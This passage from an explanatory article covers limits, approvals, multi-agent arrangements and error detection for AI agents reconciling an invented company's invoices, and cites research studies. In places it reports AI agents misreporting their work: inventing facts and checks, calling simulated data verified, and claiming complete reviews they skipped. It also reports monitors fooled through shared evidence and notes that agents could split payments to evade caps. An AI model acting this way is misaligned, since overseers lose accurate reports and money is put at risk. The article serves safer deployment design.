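A limit on each payment does not limit the total. Suppose the invented company later allows its agents to accept differences of up to €20 without asking. With 400 invoices a month, they could accept €8,000 of wrong charges without breaking the rule. An agent might also divide a €60 difference into three entries of €20.

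A monthly cap of €300 would prevent most of this loss, provided the finance system applies it to the whole group's combined spending. If three agents each had a cap of €300, they could spend €900 in total. The system also has to reserve the money before it approves a payment. Otherwise, two agents could both see that €50 was left and each spend €40.

In one case from IMDA's framework, Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, uses an agent for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues a credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the maximum combined bank transfer. That maximum equals base salaries plus a margin, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the limits. A payment to the wrong employee could still fit within the maximum, because it limits only the total.

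### Which actions need approval

Most office actions fall into four classes. For the invented company, the rules might look like this:

| Class | Examples | Approval beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up an invoice, an order or a contract | No, within the records listed in the assignment |
| Draft | Write the table, the report and unsent emails | No, within one folder and the outbox |
| Reversible change | Correct an order number in the order system | Yes, once for each type of change, with a cap on how many |
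| Irreversible or external act | Send an email, make a payment, delete the only copy of a file | Yes, for each act or for a batch that the approver can see in full |

The assignment above authorises only reading and drafting, but both still need limits. An agent that reads one supplier's prices can put them into an email to another, and a wrong figure in a draft can do harm if the head of purchasing relies on it before anyone checks it.

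Being able to undo a change helps only if the system keeps the earlier version and someone notices that something is wrong. Anyone with administrator rights could have restored the old name of the agent's account, but nobody did. Some changes also become irreversible once others act on them. IMDA mentions changes that lead to a contract or a sale, and a corrected order might cause a supplier to ship goods.

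IMDA recommends that a person approve irreversible actions such as payments, permanent deletion and outgoing messages. If that person is unreachable, the system should refuse the action. The approval also has to apply to exactly what the agent will do. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's request may change between the check and the action. If the buyer approves an email that mentions €120 and the agent can still edit it, the supplier may receive an email with a different amount. The outbox should therefore lock each message when the buyer approves it.

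Some actions should remain off limits even when a person is available to approve them. Dayos, a company that sells agents for business software, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically supervise the work. In IMDA's account, the agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, including password resets, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer decides. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. This is a useful way to sort actions, but the account gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether Dayos drew the lines in the right places. At the invented company, changes to suppliers' bank details would be prohibited.

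### What tight limits cost

Every limit will sometimes block legitimate work. Wang and colleagues cite a test of CaMeL, a system that stops untrusted text from controlling what an agent does and checks what the agent is allowed to do with the data. Agents completed 77% of their tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defence. If limits reduced the share of acceptable results at the invented company in the same proportion, that share would fall from 60% to 55%, and the expected saving for 40 invoices would fall from 17 minutes to 11. The limits would still be worthwhile if they reduced the expected loss from undetected errors by more than six minutes.

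Requests for approval can take much more time. The agents save the company 17 minutes per 40 invoices, or 170 minutes a month for 400 invoices. If a person had to approve two lookups per invoice and spent 30 seconds on each lookup, the approvals would take 400 minutes. The buyer's check of the disputed amounts takes only about an hour. People may also begin to approve requests without reading them when there are too many. According to @IT, NIST compares this risk to the fatigue caused by repeated login confirmations.

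According to @IT, NIST suggests using a "flight plan" instead, in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and the system stops the agent if it leaves that range. A four-part assignment can serve as such a plan if the company's systems enforce its list of actions and its budget. An agent could then read 800 records without interrupting anyone, but would need permission to open a payroll file.

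The company will probably set some limits wrongly at first. It could log refused requests to find the limits that get in the way of the work, for example if the agents often need delivery notes from a folder they cannot open. The agents should not be able to widen their own access. Progent, a research system that Wang and colleagues describe, can tighten an agent's permissions automatically but needs approval to expand them.

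## Choosing how the agents divide the work

The assignment and permissions limit what the group may do, but they don't determine how many agents it needs or which agent does what. The invented company can use a single agent, appoint a coordinator, or let several agents work out their roles themselves.

### Four arrangements

A single agent would handle all 400 invoices, the report and the emails. Suppose each invoice, with its order and delivery record, takes up 2,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The total is 800,000 tokens, close to the one-million limit of a model such as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent's own notes soon fill the rest, so the harness has to replace older material with summaries, and details can disappear. But the same agent sees every invoice from a supplier. If the box maker charges €120 for delivery three times in a month, the agent may recognise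 a regular charge instead of reporting three overcharges.

A coordinator might have four agents reconcile 100 invoices each while others prepare the report and the emails. This is fast, but the results depend on how the coordinator divides the work. If it divides the invoices by invoice number, the box maker's three invoices may go to three different agents, and none of them will see that the charge recurs. Dividing them by supplier would avoid this.

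In a fixed order with free roles, a person sets the order in which the agents work, but each agent picks its own role after reading what the earlier agents produced. The first might match invoices with orders. The next might compare the resulting table with the delivery records, and a later one might notice that no agent has looked at the contracts. An agent with nothing useful to add can abstain. The work takes longer than it would in parallel because the agents take turns, so five turns of 20 minutes each take an hour and 40 minutes.

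When all the agents choose roles at once, each does so without seeing the others' choices. Four of six agents might start reconciling invoices while none writes the emails. Announcing their intentions first does not reliably solve the problem, because four agents that learn they all plan to reconcile invoices may all switch to drafting the report.

### The case for free roles

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared these ways of organising a group, though not with a single agent. The experiment covered about 20,810 configurations, eight models and groups of four to 256 agents. A separate language model graded each result from 1 to 4 on four criteria, and the quality score is the total divided by the maximum:

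Q = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + readiness for use) / 16

Even the worst possible answer therefore scores 0.25. The main comparisons came from a pilot with eight agents and a later test with 16.

| Arrangement | What an agent sees before it starts | Pilot, GPT-4.1-mini | Later test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, free roles | The finished work of all earlier agents | 0.724 | 0.875 |
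| Coordinator | The role that the coordinator assigned | 0.640 | 0.767 |
| All at once, after announcing intentions | The roles that the others intend to take | 0.510 | Not reported |
| All at once | Who took which role in earlier tasks | 0.503 | Not reported |

In the later test, agents working in a fixed order averaged 14 of 16 points, while those with a coordinator averaged about 12.3. The tasks, such as planning a company's move to a stricter network security system, had 10 to 20 steps across at least three fields. DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5 also did about 12% better in the fixed order than with a coordinator. In the pilot, agents did 44% better in the fixed order than with full autonomy.

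A separate test with eight agents compared self-chosen roles with fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 3.5% higher with self-chosen roles (0.594 against 0.574), while GLM-5 scored 9.6% lower (0.519 against 0.574). Dochkina concludes that only models above some threshold of ability benefit from choosing their own roles.

Increasing the group from 64 to 256 agents brought no clear gain. With GPT-4.1-mini, quality went from 0.964 to 0.967, a difference that could easily be chance, while the cost rose 4.6-fold. About 45% of the 256 agents did nothing, which is unsurprising because this test used only the easiest tasks, with three to five steps and no dependencies between them. The score of 0.964 also left almost no room to improve, so the result does not show what 256 agents could do with harder work.

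### What the experiment leaves open

The paper's title recommends dropping hierarchy and roles, but the comparison with the coordinator does not isolate the effect of either. Agents in the fixed order saw all the work finished before their turn, whereas the coordinator's agents worked in parallel from one agent's plan. The extra information could explain the fixed-order agents' better scores, even if choosing their own roles did not help. To separate the two effects, Dochkina would have needed to test agents that worked in a fixed order and saw earlier results but had assigned roles.

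The results for GLM-5 suggest that seeing other agents' finished work matters more than choosing roles. GLM-5 did worse in the eight-agent test when agents chose their own roles, yet it still gained 12% from the fixed order, where agents also chose their roles. Claude gained only a third of a point out of 16 from free choice of roles, and Dochkina gives no significance test for that gain. The tests differ too much to subtract one effect from the other. Still, the paper gives a company better grounds for letting agents see each other's finished work than for letting them choose their roles.

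The scores also call for caution because Dochkina generated all the tasks artificially, no person graded the answers and, as Dochkina acknowledges, a model acting as judge may favour long ones. Some rankings are surprising. In a test with fixed roles and 32 agents, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and the much newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 0.689. Dochkina takes this as a sign that strong models perform worse under imposed structures. The gap could also come from the judge's preferences, or from limits on model access that kept some models from completing all their tasks.

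Quality was lowest on tasks with conflicting interests and incomplete information, such as a dispute over resources between a chief executive, the lawyers and the head of finance. GPT-4.1-mini averaged 0.614 on these tasks and scored only 1.66 out of 4 for completeness. In the fixed order, the three stronger models scored between 0.579 and 0.629. Parts of the supplier report resemble these tasks. Purchasing may want its €120 back while production mainly wants the boxes to keep arriving, and the choice of arrangement seems to help little with such conflicts.

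### One agent against a group

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares groups of agents with a single agent, which Dochkina's experiment does not. It covers 260 combinations of model, test and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Groups and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table shows the average share of tasks completed by a single agent, a group with a coordinator, and a group of peers that discuss the task until they agree.

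| Test | One agent | Coordinator | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent: work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| WorkBench: common office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software repairs | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| PlanCraft: planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis gained the most, by 80.8% with a coordinator, because its parts are largely independent. One agent could read regulatory news, another the company's filings, and a third could study its operations, before the coordinator combined their findings. Groups did worse than a single agent in PlanCraft, where each step depends on the one before. A single agent could build a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the blocks and crafting the wall. A group split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the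 crafting required any work. Groups whose agents did not communicate did even worse, scoring 70% below the single agent.

Across all six tests, groups scored 0.3% lower than single agents on average. Coordinators did slightly better than peers in finance and slightly worse in office tasks, so the 14% advantage over a coordinator that Dochkina found probably does not hold for every kind of work. However, Kim and colleagues did not test a fixed order with free roles, and their peers debated in rounds rather than all choosing at once.

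WorkBench is the closest match to office work, and its results give little reason to use a group. Kim and colleagues argue that coordination adds more overhead when a task needs many tools. WorkBench has the most, with 16, yet peers did best there. The paper also gives two incompatible WorkBench results for groups that combine a coordinator with peer discussion. One passage puts them about 1% below the single agent, while another gives a success rate of only 21%. The effect of having many tools is therefore uncertain.

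Kim and colleagues also offer a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent completes more than about 45% of tasks. The rule fitted 15 of 16 combinations of model and test in the two benchmarks on software and command-line work. Its statistical basis is weaker than the paper suggests, because the term for diminishing returns from extra agents does not reach the usual level of significance in the strictest checks. The finding that groups do better on tasks where a single agent also does well does pass those checks. Extra agents can also reduce performance when a single agent scores below 45%. On Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, the single agent completed 34.4% of tasks, and adding a coordinator reduced this to 27.8%.

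This paper also reports that groups without communication amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for groups with a coordinator. These figures, which are easy to misread, estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause during a run. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1- to 1.3-fold.

The biggest obstacle to applying these results is the length of the runs. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, whereas the invented company allows up to 1,500 tool calls. Over such a long run, a single agent may lose track of material that several agents could have divided among themselves. The equal budget also put groups at a disadvantage, because each agent got only a share. This is a fair test of which arrangement uses the same money better, but a company might be willing to pay more for a better report.

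### How many agents

Communication grows faster than the group. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns T to the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula gives about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The researchers conclude that, with a fixed budget, each agent has too little left for its own work once there are more than three or four agents. The limit also varies by model. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while peer agents using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

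*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the best group size for web development at about eight agents, where each agent used the fewest tokens. Total token use kept rising as the group grew, so a group of eight doesn't minimise tokens for the whole job, and token use doesn't measure the quality of the result. These findings don't carry over directly to invoices, but they suggest that the invented company should compare one agent with four or five and need not consider groups of 50.

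### How groups fail

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports that seven popular multi-agent systems failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. The researchers examined 1,642 run records and sorted the failures into 14 types. Problems with system design, such as agents disregarding the assignment, accounted for 44.2% of failures. Another 32.3% came from problems between agents, and the remaining 23.5% came from stopping too early or checking the work badly.

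Agents rarely kept useful information to themselves (0.8% of failures) or ignored what another agent told them (1.9%). They more often carried on despite an ambiguity (6.8%) or drifted away from their task (7.4%). A single agent can also make both of these last two mistakes, so the percentages do not show how many failures a company would avoid by using one agent. The percentages also come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 and have probably changed since. The failure types are still useful for deciding what to look for in a trial run.

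A list of failure types does not show which ones decide the outcome. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, classifies only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and the same failures might be just as common in successful ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) compares failed and successful runs of agents that carry out diagnostic investigations. Agents using Gemini 3 Flash wrongly approved faulty work in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Bad checking was thus clearly linked to failure, although a harder case may both cause the failure and make checking more difficult.

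Agents that can see each other's work do not necessarily check it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that worked in a fixed sequence to estimate a probability. The later agents produced a confident estimate without ever checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, criticism among peers suppressed a correct minority view. These individual cases do not show how common either problem is.

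Both problems could occur at the invented company. In a fixed order, the first agent might list the box maker's €120 as an overcharge, and every later agent might accept that entry. Among peers, one agent might suggest that the charge was agreed and then give in because three others disagree. The assignment's rule to mark unmentioned charges "open" protects against both problems better than either arrangement, because the question then goes to someone who can find out whether the charge was agreed.

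### What people should keep control of

Dochkina accompanies the experiment with a proposal that gives people more control over why the agents do something and less over how they do it:

- People alone decide the mission, the values and the agents' right to abstain.
- Agents can propose changes to the metrics, governance and audits, but people have to approve them.
- Agents set the details of coordination themselves, such as batch sizes and thresholds, and test alternatives against each other.

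For the supplier report, people would keep control of the goal and approve any change to what counts as an overcharge, while the agents could decide which of them reads which invoices. Dochkina presents this as a theoretical model and has not tested it in practice.

The line between purpose and method is less clear than the proposal implies. If the agents could accept differences of up to €20 without asking and raised that limit to €50, the change would look technical but would give away the company's money. The right to abstain also has a drawback. Dochkina reports that weaker models abstain too often and leave parts of a task undone, so the harness would have to check that an agent has taken on each part of the report. It would be safer for the company to let agents change only settings that cannot affect a payment, a permission or the standard for acceptance.

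Agents can also change their roles between tasks instead of during them. *Evolve as a Team* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Meta-Team, in which the agents receive the result and its evaluation after each task and discuss what went wrong. They then revise their own instructions, their notes on their teammates, and the group's roles and rules. On six benchmarks of long tasks, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Meta-Team outperformed the same hand-designed group without revisions by 6.6% on average. It also outperformed a single agent, which supports the idea that groups are more useful in long runs.

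Hao and colleagues allowed revisions on about 20 tasks per benchmark and then froze them before the test. Similarly, the invented company could let the agents propose new rules after each monthly report, and the clerk could approve them before the next one, though he would need to read them carefully. After the complaint from the box maker, for example, the agents might propose treating all delivery charges under €150 as agreed. That would prevent another unfounded accusation but would also let through every real overcharge of that kind.

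### When a group is worth its cost

Developers disagree about whether to use groups of agents. Kim and colleagues write that Anthropic built a multi-agent system for research and reported that agents used 15 times as many tokens, but they do not say what this was compared with. They also cite a post by another developer, Cognition AI, titled "Don't build multi-agents". Whether a company should use a group depends on how much it improves the result and what that improvement is worth.

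In the earlier calculation, a clerk needed 120 minutes to reconcile 40 invoices by hand and accepted 60% of the agents' results. Each additional percentage point of accepted results saves 1.2 minutes. Suppose a single agent achieves the 60% and its fees equal four minutes of the clerk's time, the lower of the two fees in that calculation. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, peers took 3.6 times as many turns as a single agent. If fees rise in proportion to turns, using peers adds fees worth about ten minutes of the clerk's time. If the peers improve the success rate by 3.5 points, as on WorkBench, they save only about four minutes, and the company is worse off.

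A group would break even at an improvement of about nine points. If the improvement were 28 points, as in financial analysis, a group with a coordinator would save 34 minutes, for extra fees equivalent to about 11 minutes. An improvement that large is less likely when a single agent already succeeds 60% of the time. Under Kim and colleagues' 45% rule, a group would also be a poor choice here, though the rule may not be reliable.

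Some parts of the report are better suited to several agents than others. Four agents could divide the reconciliation by supplier, since one supplier's invoices seldom affect another's. One agent should write all 12 pages of the draft from the combined table, because the totals, explanations and summary have to agree. Preparing the emails is a small job, but a separate agent may still be worthwhile for security. The agent that reads suppliers' documents, which may contain planted instructions, would then have no access to the outbox.

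Little of this requires self-organisation. The supplier report has the same parts every month, so a person can assign the roles once and adjust them when something goes wrong. Letting agents choose their own roles makes more sense when assignments vary so much that nobody can tell beforehand what expertise each one will need. Even then, the agents should see each other's finished work before they choose.

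The company could start with a single agent and test a group of agents on invoices from past months. By the usual statistical standards, it would need to run about 50 batches of 40 invoices through each arrangement to detect an improvement as large as the one in financial analysis. At ten batches a month, that is five months of old invoices if both arrangements process the same ones. Detecting an improvement as small as the one on WorkBench would take nearly 3,000 batches, or about 24 years of invoices.

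## Detecting errors while the work is under way

However the invented company organises its agents, one of them may wrongly record the box maker's €120 delivery charge as an overcharge. To correct this without help, the agents have to notice that something is wrong, find the entry or decision that caused it, and fix it. An agent that can do one of these things may not be able to do the others. For example, it may see that its total disagrees with the ledger but not know which of the 400 invoices caused the difference.

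### What models overlook in their own reasoning

Asking an agent to check its own work does not reliably improve its reasoning unless the check draws on outside information, according to *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long agent tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) had already found that when models reconsidered their answers without such information, the answers often got no better and sometimes got worse.

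What has changed is the explanation. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, asked whether models are unable to recognise their own errors or simply treat their own reasoning differently from other text. A harness labels every piece of text that a model receives, for example as a user's message, a tool's result or the model's own earlier reasoning. The experiment changed only this label:

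1. A model solved a problem in arithmetic or logic.
2. The researchers inserted a wrong claim into its reasoning, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and kept the problems in which the model carried on without correcting it.
3. They told the model to audit its reasoning. In some versions they also repeated the claim, word for word, as a user's message, a calculator's result or an entry in the system's memory.
4. Another model judged whether the answer explicitly identified the claim as wrong.

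The experiment covered nine models in 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 problems each. The table shows how often some of the models rejected the claim.

| Model and subject | Claim only in the model's own reasoning | Claim repeated under the most effective outside label |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, logic | 0% | 93.3% (user) |
| Llama-3.3-70B, arithmetic | 0% | 86.7% (memory) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, arithmetic | 16.7% | 70.0% (memory) |
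| GPT-4o, arithmetic | 40.0% | 90.0% (user) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, arithmetic | 53.3% | 93.3% (user or memory) |
| gpt-oss-20B, arithmetic | 76.7% | 93.3% (user or memory) |

In 10 of the 12 combinations, at least one outside label produced a statistically significant gain. The largest gain in each ranged from 23 to 93 percentage points. The gain for gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model that already caught most of the errors, could be due to chance.

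Chen and colleagues tested whether repeating the claim helped merely by pointing the model to it. When they repeated it inside the model's own reasoning, the correction rate of Qwen2.5-72B rose by only 6.7 points. When they gave the same model a general warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors, the rate fell from 16.7% to 3.3%.

The experiment measured whether models reported an error, not whether they got the right answer. Models often worked out the correct value without mentioning the wrong one, and the outside labels made no significant difference to the final answers. In office work, an unreported error can still do harm, because the wrong figure may remain in a table that another agent uses. A larger problem is that the researchers knew which claim was wrong because they had inserted it, whereas a company would have to find the claim before it could relabel it.

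Outside labels can also mislead a model. Models rarely adopted a wrong claim from memory by default, but when Qwen2.5-72B was told to treat the memory as true and not to verify it, its rate of adopting wrong claims rose from 3.3% to 70%. The invented company should therefore not tell its agents that their colleagues' notes are verified. It can reasonably pass a finished table to a separate agent instead of asking the agent that wrote it to reread it, but the new agent still needs a way to find the wrong line.

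### Errors without an error message

Agents depend heavily on signals from their tools to notice when something has gone wrong. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) introduced faults into the tools of six models working on 24 multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or trading shares. Three of the four faults produced an error message: the tool timed out, disappeared or rejected a renamed input. The fourth returned a plausible wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

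Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message and 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without any inserted fault. If these unprompted reports were just as common in the faulty trials, the wrong value itself led to a report in only about 44% of cases:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.44

The same calculation gives 88% for faults with an error message. The correction is rough because some trials without an inserted fault contained genuine errors, such as a failed login.

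Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. An instruction to check each tool result did not help in the one pair of models that received it. The wrong numbers Kraishan used were much further off than many office errors would be. The disputed €120, for example, is only 2.5% of the €4,800 order, so an agent has less reason to find the invoice suspicious.

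Agents also often miss errors in work they take over from another agent. *CUA-Recovery* (2026) placed six agents in 2,250 desktop situations where an earlier agent had made a mistake. Even in the best result, they recognised the inherited error only 44.0% of the time. These agents had to find the error among open programs and files, which is closer to a handover between office agents than the test in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, where the wrong claim appeared on its own in a separate message.

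Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied errors that arose naturally in 2,518 runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The agents repaired software, worked at a command line or analysed biological data. They never noticed their first mistake in 38.5% of runs, and after making it they failed to complete the task in 69.5%. When there was no error message or other visible sign of the mistake, they caught it in only about one run in seven.

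The software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still completed 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. The command-line agents usually noticed their mistakes but completed only 19% of the tasks, since they had less feedback to show whether a correction worked. Rahman and colleagues describe these contrasts as directional because the samples were smaller, and language models judged whether an agent had noticed a mistake. The contrasts are still useful for office work, where feedback is often worse than in programming. For example, a spreadsheet shows no error message when someone has applied the wrong rule for delivery charges.

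The company can create some of the missing feedback. A program could compare the table with the ledger after every batch and return an error message if the totals differ. Agents that would overlook a wrong total may respond to the message. Kraishan's results make this plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because its error messages came from tools that had stopped working.

### Evidence that agents leave unused

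An agent can have the evidence it needs to detect an error and still not use it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. In nearly all of these runs, the systems were trying to answer questions by searching the web, reading files and writing code. For each run, an annotator identified the earliest error that led to the failure, then checked whether anything in the run record had contradicted that error before the failure became visible.

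Such evidence existed in 68 runs, or 72%. In 41 of them, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. These 60 runs were 88% of those with contrary evidence. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs.

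Most faults occurred early. In the 88 runs where Wang and colleagues could compare the positions of the fault and the visible failure, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the two was 67% of the run. If the supplier report used all its 1,500 tool calls and followed the same pattern, the fault would occur at about call 270, and the agents would make about 1,000 more calls before the failure became visible.

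In 42% of the faults, an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In another 26%, an agent invented a fact, a result or a check, or passed a placeholder to a tool as if it were real data. Agents misread or ignored an observation in 11%. Invented facts usually reached the final answer within a few steps, while the damage from misread observations tended to take more steps to become visible.

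Deviations were flagged in 29 runs (31%), by the agent that made the error or its coordinator in 17, by a tool or verifier in nine, and by another agent in three. The agents responded in 34 runs, sometimes without a clear warning, usually by trying again or changing the plan. No response fully removed the bad state, and only four removed part of it. Typically the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief that had caused the error, so the problem returned in a different form.

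Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their figure of zero successful responses does not show that agents never respond successfully to errors. If agents notice an error and repair it completely, the run will often succeed and therefore be excluded from the sample. The 72% and 88% also describe only failed runs and do not measure how often agents use contrary evidence in general.

Another reason for caution is that a language model, Claude, annotated the runs, and nobody measured whether people would give the same answers. In one partial comparison, covering 88 runs, Claude placed the fault within one step of the mistake that people had earlier marked as decisive 59% of the time. The two labels differ slightly in meaning, so they need not match, but the finer classifications are uncertain. The runs also involved no human colleagues and had no consequences in outside systems that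 the agents would have had to undo, so a supplier report could go wrong in ways that these records cannot show.

A text search, which does not rely on an annotator's judgement, showed that the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinator in 26 of 58 runs of one system, Magentic-One. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Human annotators had earlier blamed agents other than the coordinator for 21 of these 25 failures. The invented company's harness should therefore mark a run as incomplete when the model stops responding, and never issue a report that looks finished.

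### Finding the first mistake

Detecting that a run has gone wrong is much easier than locating the mistake. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models the full records of failed runs and asked them to find the first mistake, which people had already marked. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of command-line runs. The best result was 63.2% for biological analyses, which averaged only ten steps.

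The models often came close to the right step. GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 21.9% of software runs and came within three steps in 48.7%. That may be enough for a person who can read a few neighbouring entries, but it is less useful to a program that has to select which invoice lines to recalculate.

Errors are hard to locate partly because mistakes tend to follow other mistakes. In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. At the command line, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this increase may come from difficult tasks, which can produce several errors in a row without one causing the next. Still, the most visible error is often a consequence of another. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45.1% of all mistakes, but only about a third of them were new errors. Mistakes in reasoning were less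 common, but 69% of them were new.

In an invented example, the head of purchasing finds an email that wrongly demands €120 from the box maker. The email agent copied the amount correctly from the table, and the table agent calculated the difference correctly from the order. The first mistake was deciding to treat every charge missing from an order as an overcharge. If the agents correct only the email, the same rule will produce another unfounded demand.

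In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the problem built up gradually, with no single first mistake. Even when there is one, annotators may disagree about which step it was. Wang and colleagues placed the fault earlier than the human annotators did in 37 of 88 runs, often because a plan or list of facts already contained the assumption that an agent later acted on.

Special training can make a model better at locating mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a small model with four billion parameters, on 1,904 runs in which every step was labelled. Scout located mistakes better than the much larger general models. Using it to choose the best of several attempts at the same task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6% to 78.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

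This method requires several complete runs for every task, and nobody has shown that Scout works on invoices. It also suits drafts better than actions with outside effects. The invented company could produce three versions of the supplier report and keep the best, but it could not send three versions of an email and then choose one.

Dividing the work into smaller parts is a simpler way to narrow the search. If a program checks every batch of 40 invoices and the fourth batch fails, the agents can begin with those 40 invoices and the rules they applied to them. Recording the order number, the order version and the rule behind each result also helps. A clerk who sees "order contains no delivery charge, therefore overcharge" can find the weak assumption without reading hundreds of tool calls.

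### External checks for office work

An external check tests the work against something other than the agent's own opinion. For the invented company, five such checks might work as follows:

| Check | How it works in the supplier report | An error it catches | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | A program recomputes every difference and total | A sum that leaves out one row | A correct sum of wrong amounts |
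| Matching against the ledger | A program compares the number and total value of the invoices with the ledger | 20 missing invoices | A valid charge that the agents list as disputed |
| Rereading the live record | An agent opens the order again just before it drafts an email | An order that a clerk corrected during the run | An agreement that nobody entered |
| A source for every stored fact | Each note names a record, its version and the time of reading, and a program confirms that the record exists | An invented order number | A real record with wrong contents |
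| A separate reviewing model | Another model reads the contract and earlier payments and looks for reasons why a complaint might be wrong | A delivery charge agreed in the contract | An error that both models make |

The first three checks would miss the disputed €120 if the charge is not in the order system. The arithmetic is correct, the invoice is in the ledger, and the order looks the same on a second reading. A source rule would help a little, because it would show that the accusation is based on an order that does not mention delivery. That is evidence that the charge is missing from the order, but not that the supplier overcharged. Only the reviewer has a real chance of catching the error, and only if it looks at evidence that the first agents did not use.

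Wang and colleagues estimated which controls could have addressed the faults in their 95 failed runs. They judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have done so in 74% of runs, rechecking beliefs against the live environment in 43%, recording sources in 38%, and tests in 21%. They considered a rule requiring recorded sources the most direct remedy in 20 runs, more than any other control, mainly because it would have rejected invented facts. These judgements are again untested, so the percentages show how often each control might have helped, not how many failures it would have prevented. Tests would probably work better in reconciliation than in open questions, because more of the work is sums and comparisons.

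A fixed program should handle every check that can be done exactly. It costs little to run on all 400 invoices, and a convincing explanation won't make it accept a wrong total. But it checks only the conditions someone wrote into it, and somebody has to keep those up to date. If the company starts paying in a second currency, a program that adds up the amounts without converting them will get every mixed-currency total wrong.

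Rereading a record works best just before an agent acts on it. If an agent read the box maker's order at nine o'clock and drafts the email at two, a clerk may have added the delivery charge in between. The agent's note would then match the old order but not the current one. For the same reason, when an order changes, the agents should recheck every conclusion that relied on the old version.

When the harness summarises older material, it must keep the sources. A note that begins as "no delivery charge found in the order, contract not checked" may become "delivery charge confirmed as unjustified" after two summaries. Wang and colleagues propose that agents store each fact with its source, version and remaining uncertainty, and record which conclusions depend on it.

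A reviewing model also needs supervision. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth and colleagues, 2026), which Wang and colleagues cite, found that coding agents skipped files they were supposed to review in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, or more than half of all runs, the agents claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The harness can at least record which invoices and contracts the reviewer opened and reject a verdict on any document the reviewer did not open.

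Adding reviewers doesn't help much if they all rely on the same document. Wang and colleagues also report a result from Zanolini's *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026), a study of models that approve payments. Every reliable method of fooling the monitors used a source of evidence that several of them shared. A rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety. If three models all read the same incomplete order, their agreement about the €120 is only one piece of evidence, and one model that reads the contract adds more.

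### What a checker is worth

Suppose that agents prepare 100 drafts and 20 of them are wrong. A checker rejects some of the wrong drafts but also 10% of the 80 good ones, so it accepts 72 good drafts. If it catches 70% of the wrong drafts, it accepts the other six, and 6 of the 78 accepted drafts (7.7%) are wrong. If it catches only 30%, because it misses the same kinds of error as the agents that wrote the drafts, it accepts 14 wrong drafts, and 14 of the 86 accepted drafts (16.3%) are wrong.

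In general, let w be the share of drafts that are wrong, d the share of wrong drafts that the checker catches, and f the share of good drafts that it rejects. The share of accepted drafts that are wrong is then

w(1 − d) / [w(1 − d) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

The weaker checker does little better than no checker at all, which would leave 20% of the drafts wrong. It also wastes the time of any clerk who investigates its warnings, because eight of the 14 drafts it rejects are good.

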